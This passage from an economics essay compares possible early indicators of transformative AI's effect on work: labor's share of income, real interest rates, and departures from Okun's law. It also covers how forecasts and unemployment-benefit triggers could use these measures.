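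The tracker's design also fits poorly with the purpose of the wider project. The lab chose direct measures of economic impact over more speculative leading ones. Yet at the launch, its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, warned against relying on "anecdotes or lagging indicators of AI's effects" (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Output and productivity are reliable signs that transformation has arrived, but they would give no advance warning of it.

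### The labor share

The closest rival to the divergence test is the labor share, the part of output that firms pay out as wages and benefits. For a business sector with hourly pay $W$, hours $H$, prices $P$ and output $Y$,

$$\text{labor share} = \frac{W H}{P Y} = \frac{W/P}{Y/H}$$

When AI takes over tasks, output per hour rises, but the people who did those tasks have less bargaining power or no job, so real pay tends to lag. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of this process and points out that growth and labor's share of income have long been fairly stable in rich countries, and that AI could change either or both. Models in which machines can increasingly replace workers typically produce faster growth and a lower labor share.

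The model of Korinek and colleagues can be used to work out what change in the labor share a forecaster would look for. The changes in total labor income below follow from the paper's figures for pay and employment in cognitive and other occupations, assuming that average pay starts out equal in the two groups. The labor share starts at today's 52.7 percent.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
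|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, percent above the path without AI | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| Labor income, percent above the path without AI | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Labor share, percent | 52.2 | 49.3 | 40.0 |
| Average change in labor share, points a year | −0.15 | −1.0 | −3.6 |

The labor share's great advantage appears in the extreme scenario with fully flexible wages, where almost everyone keeps a job. Combining the 42 percent fall in cognitive pay with the 70 percent rise in other pay, total pay is roughly

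$$0.62 \times 0.58 + 0.38 \times 1.70 \approx 1.0$$

times what it would have been without AI, while output is 37 percent higher. The labor share therefore falls by about a quarter, much as it does when one worker in eight is unemployed. The unemployment rate would miss this outcome completely.

The labor share was already at a record low of 52.7 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS data going back to 1947. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, gives its peak as 66.2 percent in late 1960. By another measure, pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The two figures cover different parts of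 the economy, so a threshold for one can't be used for the other.

Most of the decline in labor's share of national income happened before generative AI existed. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) cites a speech in which Fed governor Michael Barr noted that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began falling in 2001. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) reports that economists disagree about how much of the decline to attribute to weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how businesses record income. Nordhaus adds that some of what the statistics treat as capital income is housing, depreciation or the earnings of self-employed people.

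The labor share's latest fall is somewhat faster than the old trend. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, real hourly pay rose by 0.7 percent and output per hour by 2.4 percent. If business prices rose as fast as consumer prices, the labor share fell by about 1.7 percent, or 0.9 percentage point. That is close to the pace of the substantial scenario and about twice Nordhaus's trend.

It would be wrong to attribute that to AI, though, because profits explain most of it arithmetically and their cause is unclear.

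Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7 percent over the year while labor costs per unit fell by 0.8 percent. Automation could produce that pattern, but so could higher prices or strong demand for chips. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). Carollo and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the recent pickup.

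One year is also a short time over which to judge the labor share. The share has mostly ranged between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so its ordinary swings of about three points are nearly as large as the whole effect of the substantial scenario by 2030. Revisions obscure smaller changes. In December, BLS cut its estimate of annualized growth in second-quarter hourly pay by 1.0 point, which lowers the labor share by about 0.13 point. That is at least as large as the reported fall from 52.8 to 52.7 percent between the second and third quarters.

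### Real interest rates

Interest rates could move before output does, because they depend partly on what people expect. The standard textbook rule is

$$r = \rho + \theta g$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is how impatient people are, $g$ is the growth they expect in their consumption, and $\theta$ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. With $\theta$ equal to one, a rise in expected growth from 1.5 to 5 percent a year raises the real rate by 3.5 points. If investors give that boom only a 30 percent chance, the rise is about one point.

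The Stanford lab adds a more mechanical reason. AI should make capital more productive, so firms will pay more to borrow. This depends on how easily machines can replace workers, the same elasticity that Nordhaus's tests depend on. If machines are poor substitutes for workers, adding more of them lowers the return on capital.

It is uncertain how much interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* contrasts two models. One, by Chow and colleagues, implies a large effect on interest rates. In the other, people save heavily because they don't know whether the boom will come, so rates rise only moderately. A small rise therefore doesn't rule out that investors expect transformative AI.

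The tracker uses the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds that compensate holders for inflation. Investors trade these bonds every day, and nobody revises the prices, so this is the fastest of the signs. But yields are better evidence of what investors believe than of what AI is doing to work, and investors can be wrong about AI. Government deficits, central bank policy and borrowing to build data centers also raise yields. The July reading of "mild" could reflect any of these.

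### How the signs compare

| Sign | Timing | Publication and revisions | Other common causes | Would it register AI that lowers pay but not jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment divergence | Lags output by a few quarters | Monthly unemployment, rarely revised much; quarterly GDP, revised | Recessions, labor supply, faster productivity growth | Partly, if output speeds up |
| Employment divergence | Moves with output | Monthly jobs and quarterly hours; job counts revised heavily | Ageing, lower immigration | Yes, if output speeds up |
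| Labor share | Moves with output and pay | Quarterly, revised | Profits, bargaining power, accounting | Yes |
| Productivity growth | Moves with output | Quarterly, revised heavily | Any other technology, higher utilization | Yes, but shows nothing about pay |
| Real interest rates | Could lead by years | Daily, never revised | Deficits, central bank policy | Only through expected growth |
| Software and research share of assets | Could lead, as firms invest first | Yearly asset data, revised | Any boom in software or research | Only through investment |

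None of these signs is specific to AI. Payroll data by occupation come closer, but they cover only part of the economy and are also hard to interpret.

The labor share is the best complement to Okun's law because the two give false signals in different circumstances. A surge of immigrants looking for work can raise unemployment above what the law predicts, but it doesn't by itself make pay fall far behind productivity. A rise in profit margins lowers the labor share without putting anyone out of work. If unemployment rose above the law's prediction while the labor share fell by a percentage point or more a year, immigration and higher margins would both be weaker explanations. If only the labor share fell that fast, lower pay or higher margins would be a more likely cause than mass displacement.

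In a recession, firms may cut staff faster than output, which can raise unemployment and reduce labor's share of income together. Treating these two signs as independent evidence would therefore exaggerate the case for AI.

### Forecasts and policy triggers

Surveys need to ask forecasters about growth and unemployment together, because separate predictions don't show whether they expect a divergence. For example, a forecaster might give a 20 percent chance to GDP growth above 4 percent in 2029 and a 20 percent chance to unemployment above 6 percent. If the historical relationship between growth and unemployment holds, the two will almost never happen together. If AI would cause both, the chance of both could be as high as 20 percent.

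The survey by Korinek and colleagues comes close to showing whether people expect a break in Okun's law. It used a model to turn respondents' expectations about AI into paired outcomes for GDP and unemployment, so the pairing depends on the model's assumptions. Asking people directly for the chance of fast growth with rising unemployment would show what they expect without relying on a model.

Governments could also use these data to decide when to support workers. The American Extended Benefits program already does this with unemployment data, providing extra weeks of benefits in states where unemployment passes set thresholds. An unemployment trigger would work if AI put many people out of work, but not in the flexible-wage scenario, in which AI cuts office pay instead of jobs.

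An Okun residual would make a reasonable second trigger for unemployment benefits, since most of its past false alarms came during or just after recessions, when unemployed people needed help anyway. A trigger based on labor share would cover lower pay, but if set to fire at record lows, it would have fired repeatedly since the decline began in 2001. Support for people whose pay has fallen would work better with a trigger based on pay in the affected occupations.
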